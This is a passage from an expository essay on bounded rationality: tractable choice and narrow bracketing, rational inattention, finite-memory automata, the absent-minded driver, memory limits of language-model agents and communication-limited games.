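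Theorem 3 may be too strong as stated in the draft. Camara notes that similar methods need a small treewidth, which is a stricter condition than the theorem's. If decisions form a square grid and each interacts only with its neighbours, the treewidth grows with the grid, but the Hadwiger number never exceeds 4. For some interactions, finding the best combination on a grid is NP-hard, which seems to conflict with the theorem. Theorem 2 and the trilemma below don't rely on Theorem 3. According to Camara's website, the paper appeared at a computing conference in 2022 and is under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*.

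### The trilemma

An investor who wants to maximise the expected square root of total income could instead maximise a different, tractable utility function. The investor's choices would satisfy the expected utility axioms but could be very bad by the investor's own standard.

For example, suppose there are 100 assets and 102 equally likely states of the world. For each asset, the investor chooses between two options. The "separate" option pays 1 in one state unique to that asset. The "shared" option pays 1 in states 101 and 102, whichever the asset. An investor who brackets narrowly takes the shared option every time, because it is twice as likely to pay. The total is then 100 with probability 2/102 and otherwise 0, so the expected square root is about 0.2. Taking the separate option every time would give about 0.98. With 10,000 assets, narrow bracketing achieves only about 2 per cent of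 the best value.

Theorem 4 shows that every rational and tractable rule has this weakness for objectives like the square root. The earlier results imply that the utility function behind such a rule can link only relatively few decisions, so there is always a large group of decisions with no links among them. Camara builds the bad menu from that group. The fraction of the best value that the rule can guarantee falls towards zero as the number of decisions grows.

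A simple rule that violates the axioms does much better. The greedy rule takes the decisions in order and picks the option that is best given the choices already made, assuming that all later decisions will yield nothing. In the example, it takes the shared option for the first asset. For the second, another shared option would add only 0.41 × 2/102 to the expected square root, while the separate option adds 1/102, so it takes the separate option for that asset and all later ones. The expected square root is then 101/102, the highest possible on this menu. Camara proves that the greedy rule always obtains at least half of the best value if the objective never falls as results improve, has diminishing returns and is quick to compute.

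The greedy rule gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones, so it breaks the axiom that some mixture of the best and worst of three gambles is exactly as good as the middle one. The trilemma does not depend on this particular violation. An agent can run any rational, tractable rule alongside the greedy rule and take whichever result is better by the agent's own objective. This combined rule is tractable, does at least as well as the rational rule on every menu of this kind, and guarantees half of the best value. It violates the axioms in a different way, since the utility function it appears to maximise changes from one menu to the next.

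So for many objectives, a choice rule can have any two of these properties, but not all three: it is tractable, it satisfies the expected utility axioms, and it guarantees a positive fraction of the best value however many decisions there are. The proof that it can't have all three assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, the class of problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time with a polynomial amount of advice for each input length. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP and weaker than the one behind Theorem 2. If it were false, part of the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

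An agent can escape the trilemma in several ways even if the conjecture is true. Its objective may have few links, as a risk-neutral investor's does. It may make only a few decisions at a time; with four assets in the example, bracketing still obtains 80 per cent of the best value. Or the menus it faces may all have some helpful structure.

Critics of worst-case analysis would add that a rule could be optimal on 99 per cent of menus and adequate on the rest. In the 2023 essay *Tractable Choice*, Camara replies that such a rule is sensible but isn't rational by the standard definition, which demands the best choice every time. Camara therefore treats the objection as a reason to revise the definition of rationality instead of the definition of tractability. The reply is effective against economists who assume exact maximisation, but in making it Camara concedes that an agent may lose little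 by failing to maximise exactly.

Nobody could tell from a finite record of choices that an agent was doing something intractable. Camara reports a 2011 result by Federico Echenique and colleagues that if any utility function fits a finite set of purchases by a consumer with a budget, a tractable one does too. The theorems restrict complete rules, which also cover menus the agent has never seen.

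### How people handle linked choices

People do bracket narrowly. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to make two choices together:

- either a sure gain of $240, or a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000
- either a sure loss of $750, or a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000

Most people (73 per cent) took the sure gain and the risky loss. Ellis and Freeman (2020) explain in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* that this combination gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the two combinations as single gambles, everyone chose the better one. The effect is weaker with real money. Rabin and Weizsäcker found that 28 per cent of people chose the inferior pair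 when paid according to their choices.

The original experiment can show that someone fails to combine the two choices, but not that they consider each one in isolation. Ellis and Freeman designed experiments to test both. Participants divided money between assets, divided it between other people, or shopped for fictitious goods whose values the experimenters had set. Each person faced five rounds, each with one or two parts, and was paid based only on a round's total across its parts. The same part appeared in more than one round. Someone who brackets narrowly will make the same choice in that part each time, while someone who considers the total may adjust their choice to the other part.

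In the published version, *Revealing choice bracketing* (2024), Ellis and Freeman report that 40 to 43 per cent of participants were consistent with narrow bracketing and 0 to 16 per cent with broad bracketing (considering all the parts together). They then classified each person by the best-fitting model, adjusting for how much behaviour each model allows. This put 74 per cent in the narrow group, 13 per cent in the broad group and 6 per cent in between. The narrow group therefore includes many people whose choices did not fit narrow bracketing exactly.

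Other experiments test what people do when a problem is hard. In the knapsack problem, a person has to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, give an example with ten items and a limit of 265:

| Value | 31 | 141 | 46 | 30 | 74 | 105 | 119 | 160 | 59 | 71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
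| Weight | 21 | 97 | 32 | 21 | 52 | 75 | 86 | 116 | 43 | 54 |

If items are packed in order of value per unit of weight, the first five go in. They are worth 322 and leave 42 units of capacity, but the lightest remaining item weighs 43, so nothing else fits. The best choice is the items worth 141, 74 and 160, which weigh exactly 265 and are worth 375 in total. This choice leaves out the item with the highest value per unit of weight.

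Bossaerts and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants had five minutes to solve each problem, which had 10 to 12 items, while a computer added up the values and weights for them. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by how many items a standard method must fix before the value-per-weight rule can complete the best solution. About 77 per cent of participants solved the problems where this number was 0, but about 7 per cent solved those where it was 4. Participants put more effort into the harder problems but rarely used the full five minutes.

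This is good evidence that the amount of computation a problem requires affects how well people do. The participants reached their limits on problems far too small for the theorems about polynomial and exponential time to apply, so the results are not evidence about the boundary between the two. Twelve items have only 4,096 subsets, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second.

### Does intractability explain bracketing in small problems?

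Tversky and Kahneman's problem has four combinations, and comparing them takes only addition. Ellis and Freeman's rounds never had more than two parts. Intractability can't be the direct reason people bracket in these experiments, since even checking every combination would be quick. Camara's axiom also places no restriction on a finite set of menus.

A possible, more indirect explanation is that people face thousands of linked choices in a lifetime and may have developed a habit of making them separately, which they apply even when combining them would be easy. Working out when to combine choices also takes effort. This could be right, but Camara's theorems don't establish it. They show what a perfectly consistent and tractable chooser would have to do, and don't cover how people form habits or when they would abandon them.

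When Tversky and Kahneman added up the outcomes for people in their second presentation, nobody chose badly, so the difficulty was not in comparing the combinations. A simpler explanation may be that people did not think of adding. Ellis and Freeman argue that bracketing looks like a rule of thumb, because few people fall between narrow and broad bracketing. They suggest that people may not know how to combine choices, may not realise how much they would gain, or may prefer to keep things simple, but did not try to separate these explanations. If computation were the main cause, people should combine choices more often when there are fewer choices and the arithmetic is easier. An experiment could test this by varying both while keeping the money at stake the same.

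### Decisions in sequence

Decisions made over time are also linked, because today's action changes what tomorrow's options are worth. In a Markov decision process, the agent can handle these links one step at a time by working backwards. Planning 30 days for the factory machine, which has three states and two actions, takes only 540 multiplications, because each day requires averaging over three next states for each of the six combinations of state and action.

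In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that this problem is P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in P under reductions stricter than the usual polynomial-time ones. Dividing the work among many processors therefore probably wouldn't make planning dramatically faster. The running time is polynomial in the number of states, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of parts in the machine.

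Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that POMDPs with a limited number of steps are PSPACE-complete, by turning a logical formula into a game against chance. The formula is a list of statements about yes-or-no variables. First, chance secretly picks one of the statements. The agent and a coin then take turns setting the variables, and the agent sees how the coin lands. The agent loses if the secret statement is false.

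If the agent knew which statement chance had picked, it would only need to make that one true. Because it doesn't know, it can be certain of not losing only if it has a strategy that makes every statement true, however the coin lands. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. The game has few states, because each one records only the secret statement, whose turn it is, and whether the statement is already true. The problem is hard because the agent must choose actions that suit many hidden states at once.

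If the agent sets all the variables and observes nothing, the problem becomes NP-complete. A plan is then a short list of actions, and a computer can quickly check how well a given list does. Madani and colleagues showed that the same kind of problem is undecidable when the list has no length limit.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also considered an agent with unlimited time to prepare. They showed that, under a standard conjecture, there are partially observable problems where even this agent could not follow an optimal policy using polynomial time and memory at each step. The optimal policy for these problems is therefore outside Feasible(M) for any machine M with such limits, as well as hard to find.

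### Choosing a whole policy in advance

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, requires an agent to choose a policy, which assigns an action to each possible observation. The agent chooses the policy that is best according to its initial beliefs, then takes the action that policy assigns to what it has observed.

One motivation is a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. An agent that has already seen tails gains nothing by paying. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, compared with $0 for refusing. Updateless decision theory therefore recommends paying.

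There are as many policies as yes-or-no rules in the counting argument. An agent that makes ten yes-or-no observations and then chooses between two actions has 1,024 possible histories and 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. Checking them all at a billion policies a second would take more than 10²⁹¹ years. But any one of these policies fits into 128 bytes, so an agent that had found the best one could easily follow it.

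In ordinary problems the agent never has to search through the policies. If the action after one history affects only what happens in that history, the expected utility of a policy is a sum of 1,024 separate terms. The agent can maximise each term independently, or wait to see which history occurs, update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose the best action then. This is narrow bracketing with a separable utility function, and it achieves the same expected utility as searching through every policy.

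Updateless decision theory leads to different choices only when histories are linked, as the two results of the coin toss are in the mugging. Dai gave another example in 2010. Someone copies the agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and pays each of them $10 if they choose different options without communicating. A good policy has to assign different actions to the observations "I am number 1" and "I am number 2", so the agent can't decide the two cases separately.

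With two copies, the best policy is easy to find. Suppose instead that there are 1,024 copies, and that certain pairs earn a prize if their members choose differently. The best policy then divides the copies into two groups so that as many of those pairs as possible are split. This is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. The agent can again work through the pairs step by step if they form a sparse pattern, such as a chain, but if every copy is paired with many others, no known method finds the best policy quickly in every case. An agent that updates before choosing avoids the search, but it may lose the prizes that depend on coordinating across histories.

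## Limits on what an agent can observe and remember

The last two sections covered the work of using information an agent already has. An agent can also lack information, and a faster computer does not help with that. A clue may never reach the agent's sensors, as when the fruit trader has a blocked nose. It may reach them without the agent taking it in, as when the trader smells the crate while thinking about something else. The agent may also take it in and later lose it, as when the trader smells the crate on Monday and forgets the result by Tuesday.

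### Clues that never arrive

An agent function depends only on the history of observations, so the agent must act the same way in any two situations that produce the same history. For example, a buyer who can't see inside a crate can't follow the rule "buy the crate if it is sound", because sound and rotten crates look alike. The rule is not an agent function for that buyer, and no program can implement it on any machine with the same sensors.

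A trader who could see inside would buy only the sound crates, one in three, and earn an average of €6.67 per crate on offer. A trader who can only smell them buys the 40 per cent that smell fresh, which are worth €10 on average, and so earns €4 per crate on offer, €2.67 less. A trader who can do neither earns nothing.

Decision theory can handle limits on what an agent observes, because it defines the best choice relative to what the agent has observed. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is designed for this case, but it still assumes that the agent uses every observation it receives and forgets none of them. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) describes this as an assumption of rational belief formation and proposes a more general model in which forming a memory is part of the decision problem.

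### Putting a price on attention

The economist Christopher Sims proposed treating attention as a communication channel. In the model of Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, an agent's actions can depend on what it observes only through a channel of finite capacity. Measuring capacity requires a measure of information, and Sims took it from Shannon. The entropy of an uncertain fact x is

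H(x) = −Σₓ P(x) · log P(x)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fact the agent is certain of has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between x and a clue y is the amount by which observing y reduces the entropy of x on average, which is also how Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, defines it:

I(x; y) = H(x) − E[H(x | y)]

In the crate example, the probability that the crate is sound starts at ⅓, which gives an entropy of 0.92 bits. A fresh smell raises the probability to ⅔, which leaves the entropy unchanged, while any other smell lowers the probability to 1/9 and the entropy to 0.50 bits. The average entropy after smelling is 0.67 bits, so smelling a crate provides about a quarter of a bit of information.

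Now suppose information has a price λ per unit, and the agent may learn anything it likes about its options before choosing. It can ask precise questions about some facts, vague questions about others, and none about the rest. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, showed that the best strategy picks action i with probability

P(i | v) = P⁰ᵢ · exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ P⁰ⱼ · exp(vⱼ/λ)

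Here vᵢ is the true value of action i, and P⁰ᵢ is its default probability, meaning how often the agent picks it on average over all the situations it might be in. For each unit of probability moved from action j to action i, the agent gains vᵢ − vⱼ but incurs an extra penalty of λ[log(Pᵢ/P⁰ᵢ) − log(Pⱼ/P⁰ⱼ)]. At the best strategy the gain equals the penalty, and rearranging that equation gives the exponential rule.

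For example, suppose one of two actions is worth 1 and the other 0, each is equally likely to be the better one, and the price of information is 0.5 per unit of about 1.44 bits (the unit that comes from using natural logarithms). The defaults are then even, and the agent picks the better action with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 7.39/8.39, or about 88 per cent. This costs 0.16 and leaves 0.72 on average, the most the agent can get. Learning for certain which action is better would cost 0.35 and leave 0.65, while guessing would cost nothing and earn 0.5 on average.

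If the stakes double, so that the better action is worth 2, the agent pays for more information and is right 98 per cent of the time. In Sims's original version, the agent has a fixed capacity instead of a price for information. If that capacity allows it to be right 88 per cent of the time, it stays at 88 per cent whatever the stakes.

The default probabilities are part of the solution. Suppose the agent initially believes that action 1 is better with probability 80 per cent. Its default for action 1 is then 89 per cent. It picks action 1 98 per cent of the time when that action is better, but picks action 2 only 47 per cent of the time when action 2 is better. Whichever action it picks, it has learned just enough to be 88 per cent sure that the action is the better one. If it is more than 88 per cent sure at the outset, it learns nothing and picks the action it already believes is better.

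*Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) applies this to hiring. An employer who expects applicants from some group to be well above or well below the required standard may decide without reading their applications, so small differences in what employers expect of groups can lead to large differences in how they treat applicants.

### Random search with the same result

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) uses the same mathematics for an agent that can evaluate any option but doesn't have time to evaluate them all. The agent draws an option at random from a distribution that reflects its prior knowledge. It accepts an option of utility U with probability exp(α(U − U*)), where U* is an aspiration level, usually the highest utility possible, and α corresponds to 1/λ. If it rejects the option, it draws another.

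With two options worth 1 and 0 and α = 2, the agent always accepts the better option and accepts the worse one with probability e⁻², or 13.5 per cent. It therefore chooses the better option about 88 per cent of the time, exactly as the formula requires. This takes fewer than two draws on average and does not require summing the exponentials in the denominator.

Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million policies, whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. The number of policies the agent inspected grew roughly in proportion to α, while its utility rose more and more slowly. Setting α = 10 works out to about 19 draws and an average utility of 0.89, compared with ⅓ for picking at random and 1 for inspecting all million. The number of draws depends on the proportion of good options, not the total, so searching a billion policies with the same spread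 of utilities would take no longer. If only one policy in a billion were good and the agent had no idea where to look, the search would again be hopeless.

This is close to Simon's satisficing, but with a random threshold instead of a fixed one. It is easy to implement, but someone has to choose α and the distribution the agent draws from.

### Do bits measure effort?

Two clues with the same number of bits can take very different amounts of effort to process, which is an objection to measuring the effort of attention in bits. Maćkowiak and colleagues discuss experiments in which people judge how many balls of some colour are on a screen. If there are 100 balls and the number of red ones is equally likely to be 49 or 51, finding out which is worth 1 bit. The same is true if the number is equally likely to be 10 or 90, but that takes only a glance. In a 1977 experiment, people made more errors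 when a signal appeared in an unusual place, although the place should make no difference if effort depends only on entropy.

Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, found in laboratory experiments that people adjusted their attention to the incentives, which supports the general idea of the theory. But the behaviour did not fit a cost proportional to the reduction in entropy (mutual information). A more general model fitted it better, partly because it allows some states of the world to be harder to learn about than others. Hébert and Woodford (2020), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, propose a cost that makes similar states harder to tell apart, and report that it accurately predicts the results of perceptual experiments, while a cost based on mutual information does not.

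Changing the information cost also changes the choice rule, and Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) show in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that a wide range of formulas can result. The general conclusions, such as that higher stakes lead to fewer mistakes, depend less on which cost is assumed than the figure of 88 per cent does.

*Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) points out that counting the bits in an agent's action can also miss what the agent had to learn to choose it. Suppose a lamp has a switch at each end of a corridor and is on when the two switches are in different positions. Whether the lamp is on is 1 bit of information, but neither switch alone gives any indication of it, so someone who can see only the switches has to check both, which is 2 bits.

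The encrypted weather forecast is a more extreme case. A rain-or-dry forecast contains at most 1 bit, whether or not it is encrypted, so the theory assigns both versions the same information cost, even though reading the encrypted one requires breaking a cipher. Liu makes the general point that models of inattention specify the best response to a given informational or cognitive limit, but not whether any efficient procedure could carry out that response. According to *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021), Sims himself acknowledged that the approach might not satisfy a psychologist, because it does not explain where the costs come from.

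Maćkowiak and colleagues defend entropy as a benchmark for cases where information is available in whatever form the agent wants. A person who can ask an expert "which colour is more common?" gets the answer as easily for 49 balls as for 10. This seems right, and it suggests that bits measure the effort of receiving an answer someone else has worked out but are a poor measure of the effort of working it out oneself.

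### Is the adjusted problem any easier?

The theory was meant to describe agents with limited abilities, but it gives them a harder problem to solve. An agent that accounts for the cost of attention has to choose the probability of each action in every possible state of the world, whereas an agent that ignores this cost and relies on its prior beliefs only has to compare the expected values of its actions.

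Matějka and McKay simplify the task considerably. The agent needs to find only the default probabilities, which are the ones that maximise the average over all states of

λ · log Σⱼ P⁰ⱼ · exp(vⱼ/λ)

The problem has no general formula for its solution, but any local maximum of the function is also the global maximum, so standard numerical methods can find the solution when the list of states is short. Each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the length of that list. Solving the problem again for each person in a data set is demanding even for economists with computers, so *Estimation of Rational Inattention--Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) develops a special solver for it.

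*Generalized Principal-Agency* (2022) covers a broader family of information costs. Suppose the agent already knows a way to divide its possible beliefs into regions so that its achievable utility is concave within each one (mixing two beliefs from the region never gives less than the average of their utilities). The agent then needs at most one clue per region and can find the best clues in time polynomial in the number of regions. If the agent doesn't know such a division, the general problem is intractable.

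So it is correct to object that an agent can't in general save effort by first calculating the best way to save it. Maćkowiak and colleagues reply that the theory describes people "as if" they had solved the problem, and applies best to choices that people make repeatedly. A manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day learns which lines to look at, and a driver learns where to look for road signs. The researchers accept that the theory fits new and sudden situations badly, such as when a car in front bursts a tyre and spins out of control. With this restriction the theory is plausible, but it then describes what an agent may eventually learn to do, not how it should choose the first time.

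### A memory with a fixed number of states

An agent may observe every clue but be able to remember very little. The standard model is a finite automaton with N states. Each new clue may move the machine to another state, and its state at the time of decision determines the choice. In *Learning with Finite Memory* (1970), Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover worked out how well the best such machine can do. Andrea Wilson applied the idea to human beliefs in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (2014).

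Suppose the world is either good or bad, with equal probability, and never changes. Each clue points to the truth 60 per cent of the time. An agent with unlimited memory counts the clues and sides with the majority. After 100 clues it is wrong about 2 per cent of the time, and its error falls towards zero as more arrive. But the number of possible tallies grows with the number of clues, and eventually exceeds what any fixed memory can store.

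A simple way to use N states is to number them from 0 to N − 1, then move up one for each "good" clue and down one for each "bad" clue, staying put when a clue would take the count past either end. With five states, this counter is wrong about 27 per cent of the time, however many clues it receives, because a short run of misleading clues can move it across the middle.

The machine does better if its two end states are sticky, so that a contrary clue moves it out of an end state only occasionally, say one time in 100. To see how much better, suppose the world is good. In the long run, the machine must go up from each state to the next as often as it comes back down. Clues pointing up are 1.5 times as common as clues pointing down, so it spends 1.5 times as long in each middle state as in the one below. Making the ends sticky multiplies the time at both ends by the same factor, so the time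 at the top is still 1.5^(N−1) times the time at the bottom. As the ends become stickier, the time in between shrinks towards nothing, and the machine is wrong only when it is at the bottom:

error = 1 / (1 + 1.5^(N−1))

Hellman and Cover proved that there is a limit to how well any machine with N states can perform in the long run. A designer can bring a machine as close to this limit as they like by making it less likely to leave its end states, but the machine never reaches it.

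| States | Error of the simple counter | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 36.8% | 30.8% |
| 5 | 27.5% | 16.5% |
| 10 | 11.6% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 1.7% | 0.05% |

Twenty states fit into five bits of memory, so a little memory helps a lot here. But a very sticky machine may take thousands of clues to leave the wrong end, so the right-hand column applies only to agents that receive a great many clues before deciding. Wilson therefore assumes that the agent has only a small chance of having to decide in any given round.

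### Ignoring evidence and tossing coins

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) summarises Wilson's result that, when there are more than two kinds of clue, the best N-state automaton responds only to the strongest clue for each side.

They also use an example with four clues to show why. When the world is good, the clues appear with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and when it is bad, these probabilities are reversed. Suppose a five-state machine with sticky ends moves up on clues 1 and 2 and down on clues 3 and 4. In a good world, 70 per cent of the clues push it up, so each step multiplies the odds by 7/3, and its lowest possible error is 1/(1 + (7/3)⁴), or 3.3 per cent. If it ignores clues 2 and 3, upward pushes are four times as common as downward ones, and the error falls to 1/(1 + 4⁴), or 0.4 per cent. Ignoring the weak clues helps because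 the machine has only four steps from one end to the other, and a weak clue would move it as far as a strong one.

The coin tosses also save memory. A machine that doesn't randomise must either leave an end state at the first contrary clue or ignore that clue every time. To wait for the tenth contrary clue, it would need extra states to count them. If it instead tosses a coin at each contrary clue and leaves only on heads, a coin that seldom comes up heads makes it wait about as long without counting. In ordinary expected utility theory, by contrast, some policy without randomness is always among the best, as Ortega and colleagues note.

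The machine's conclusion also depends on the order of the evidence, which makes no difference to an agent that can remember everything. Halpern and colleagues describe two five-state machines that start in neighbouring states, 1 and 2, when the world is in fact bad. The first few clues happen to point to "good", so the machines move down to states 0 and 1, where 0 is the sticky end for "good". The later clues point to "bad". The first machine stays stuck in state 0 while the second climbs to state 4, so they reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. (The paper's own text assigns the two final decisions the other way round, apparently by a slip.)

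People similarly give too much weight to first impressions, and two people who see the same evidence can end up disagreeing more. Wilson suggests that this could be a sensible use of limited memory, as do Halpern and colleagues. The model shows that the pattern needn't involve any mistake. It is weaker evidence about why people behave this way, for two reasons. A juror can remember far more than five things, and Halpern and Pass obtained the same pattern in a different model, in which reading each clue slightly lowers the agent's payoff.

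### A world that changes

End states that are hard to leave are harmful if the truth can change, because the machine will be slow to adapt. Halpern and colleagues designed automata for this case. In each round, the agent picks a safe action that pays 0 or a risky one that pays 1 in a good world and −1 in a bad one. The world occasionally switches between good and bad. The agent gets a clue about the current state only when it takes the risky action, and it never sees its payoffs.

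Their automaton takes the safe action in state 0 and the risky action in every other state. From state 0 it occasionally moves to state 1, at random, to test whether the world has improved. In the other states it moves up after a strong clue that the world is good, moves down after a strong clue that it is bad, and ignores weaker clues. Even an agent that was always told whether the world was good could earn only 0.5 per round on average, because the world is good half the time. Halpern and colleagues prove that as the number of states grows, suitably tuned automata come as close to 0.5 as desired, if the world changes rarely enough.

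Small automata also do well. With the four clues above and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a switch each round, a five-state automaton earned more than 0.4 in their experiments, and a two-state one earned more than 0.15. Always taking the same action earns 0. They don't claim that these automata are the best for their size, and they say nobody has found the best ones.

Halpern and colleagues take their human data from a competition organised by Ido Erev, Eyal Ert and Alvin Roth. People chose repeatedly between a safe option and a risky one whose payoff depended on the hidden actions of others, and researchers submitted models to predict their choices. In the most successful model, BI-Saw, people sometimes try the other option, usually repeat their last choice, and, after a surprise, choose what did best in a small sample of past rounds. The automaton has a counterpart for each behaviour. It tests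 the risky action at random, stays in its state unless a strong clue arrives, and uses that state as a summary of the last few clues. This shows only that the automaton resembles a model that predicts people well. A stricter test would fit the automaton directly to individual people's choices and see how many states they appear to use.

### The absent-minded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the best-known puzzle about forgetting in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver is going home at night on a road with two junctions. Turning off at the first leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, turning off at the second leads home, worth 4, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The junctions look identical, and on reaching one the driver can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

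A driver with a normal memory would go straight on at the first junction, turn off at the second, and get 4. The forgetful driver must do the same thing at both. If he always turns off he gets 0, and if he always goes straight on he gets 1. He can do better by tossing a coin at each junction. If he goes straight on with probability p, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The driver's expected payoff reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = ⅔. The rule "straight on, then turn off" is a valid agent function, but a program with no internal state can't implement it. One bit of memory, such as a knot in a handkerchief, would raise the driver's payoff from 4/3 to 4.

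The dispute is about what he should do when he actually reaches a junction. Suppose he has planned to use p = ⅔. He reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so the probability that he is now at the first is 1/(1 + ⅔) = 0.6. Piccione and Rubinstein let him reconsider by choosing a new p for this junction and any that follow. If he is at the first, he expects 4p − 3p², and if he is at the second, he expects 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. The total is

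0.6 · (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 · (4 − 3p)

This is highest at p = ⅓, not ⅔. He seems to have a reason to abandon the best plan as soon as he reaches a junction, although he knew all along that he would reach one. If he acted on this reasoning at every junction, using p = ⅓, he would earn only 1 on average.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the driver decides only what to do at the junction he is at. He can't change what he did at an earlier one, and at a later one he will have forgotten any new plan. So he should take it as given that he goes straight on with probability ⅔ at the other junction. Going straight on now is then worth 0.6 × (⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Turning off is worth the same, 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

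Their calculation seems better, because the reconsidering driver treats his choice as deciding what he does at both junctions but keeps the figure of 0.6, which is correct only if he follows the old plan. Still, their test shows only that a driver who reconsiders the best plan would keep it, and he might also keep a bad one. Suppose the payoffs were 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the motel. A driver who always turns off would know that he is at the first junction. He would expect to turn off at the second if he went on, so he would keep his plan and get 1. Always going straight on would get him 2. Choosing the whole policy in advance, as updateless decision theory requires, picks the better plan in both versions without using the probability of being at the first junction.

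### Language models with more history than they can read

A language-model agent can have the same problem as the driver. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, and an agent that works for days produces more text than fits. Suppose such an agent makes a payment that its program requires, and the record of the payment later drops out of the window. The agent's input may then look the same as it did before the payment, so the agent may pay again. A one-line note that stays in the window prevents this, just as the knot in the handkerchief would help the driver.

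The simplest way to handle a long history is to keep the newest text and drop the rest. The theory of small automata suggests that this wastes memory when the truth doesn't change. Remembering the last three clues takes eight states, because each clue has two possible values. If the clues are right 60 per cent of the time, going with the majority of the last three is wrong 35 per cent of the time, while the lowest possible error for an eight-state machine is 5.5 per cent. Recent clues deserve more weight when the world changes, but even then an old fact may matter more to the agent than many recent ones.

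An alternative is to train the model to decide what to keep. In *MemAgent* (2025), Hongli Yu and colleagues had a model read a long text in segments and overwrite a note of fixed length after each one, which makes the note the state of a very large automaton. They trained it on texts of 32,000 tokens with a window of about 8,000 tokens. It then answered questions about texts of up to 3.5 million tokens with less than a 5 per cent loss in performance. The model knew the question while reading, so it could tell which details to keep, which is harder for an agent that doesn't yet know what it will need to remember.

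Lost history does not explain every failure on long tasks. In *Vending-Bench*, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens per run. Every model had runs that went badly wrong, for example because it forgot orders or misread delivery schedules, but they found no clear link between these failures and when the context window filled up. The models tested are now well behind the best ones, so the result is better evidence about what caused the failures than about how often they happen today.

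Language models already act partly at random, because they sample each token from a probability distribution. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues that such agents are better modelled as drawing a hypothesis at random from their beliefs and acting on it than as maximising expected utility. The driver picks the probability that best makes up for what he can't remember, while a model's sampling helps with a lost record only if training or a designer has adjusted it for that purpose. An agent can avoid the loss by storing its full history in files, but it can read only part of that history at a time, so it has to choose which files to open.

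## Limits on communication

The members of a team can have all the information they need between them and still be unable to use it. If one partner in a fruit business smells the crates and the other does the buying, what the first partner learns helps only if they tell the second. Communication limits apply even to agents with unlimited memory and computing power.

### A game with two bits

Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms. Each receives a bit, with all four combinations equally likely, and answers with a bit of their own. They win if their answers differ when both received a 1, and if their answers match in the other three cases. They can agree on a plan beforehand but can't communicate once the game starts.

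Write a₀ and a₁ for Alice's answers when she receives 0 and 1, and b₀ and b₁ for Bob's. To win every time, they need

- a₀ = b₀
- a₀ = b₁
- a₁ = b₀
- a₁ ≠ b₁

The first three conditions make all four answers equal, which contradicts the last one. So every plan loses in at least one of the four cases and wins at most 75 per cent of the time. Always answering 0 on both sides achieves exactly that. There are only 16 plans, so one can also check them all, as *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) points out. Tossing coins doesn't help, because a random plan is a mixture of fixed plans and can't win more often than the best of them, as *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010) explains.

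Alice and Bob can win every time if Alice sends Bob one bit. She sends the bit she received and always answers 0. Bob answers 1 if her bit and his are both 1, and 0 otherwise.

The 75 per cent limit arises because, without a message, each player's answer can depend only on that player's own bit. Computational difficulty is not the cause, since a single logic gate can compute the right pair of answers from both bits. In general, a team can follow a rule only if the rule splits into one agent function per member, each depending only on what that member has observed.

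The loss from not communicating varies between games. In another of Cleve and colleagues' examples, two players claim to have coloured an odd number n of points on a ring with two colours so that neighbours always differ, which is impossible. A referee asks each player for the colour of one point, and the two points are either the same or neighbours. The best plan passes the test with probability 1 − 1/(2n), which is 83 per cent for 3 points and 99.5 per cent for 101. These figures assume that the players share no entangled quantum particles, which would let them win the two-bit game about 85 per cent of the time without communicating.

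### How many bits a controller needs

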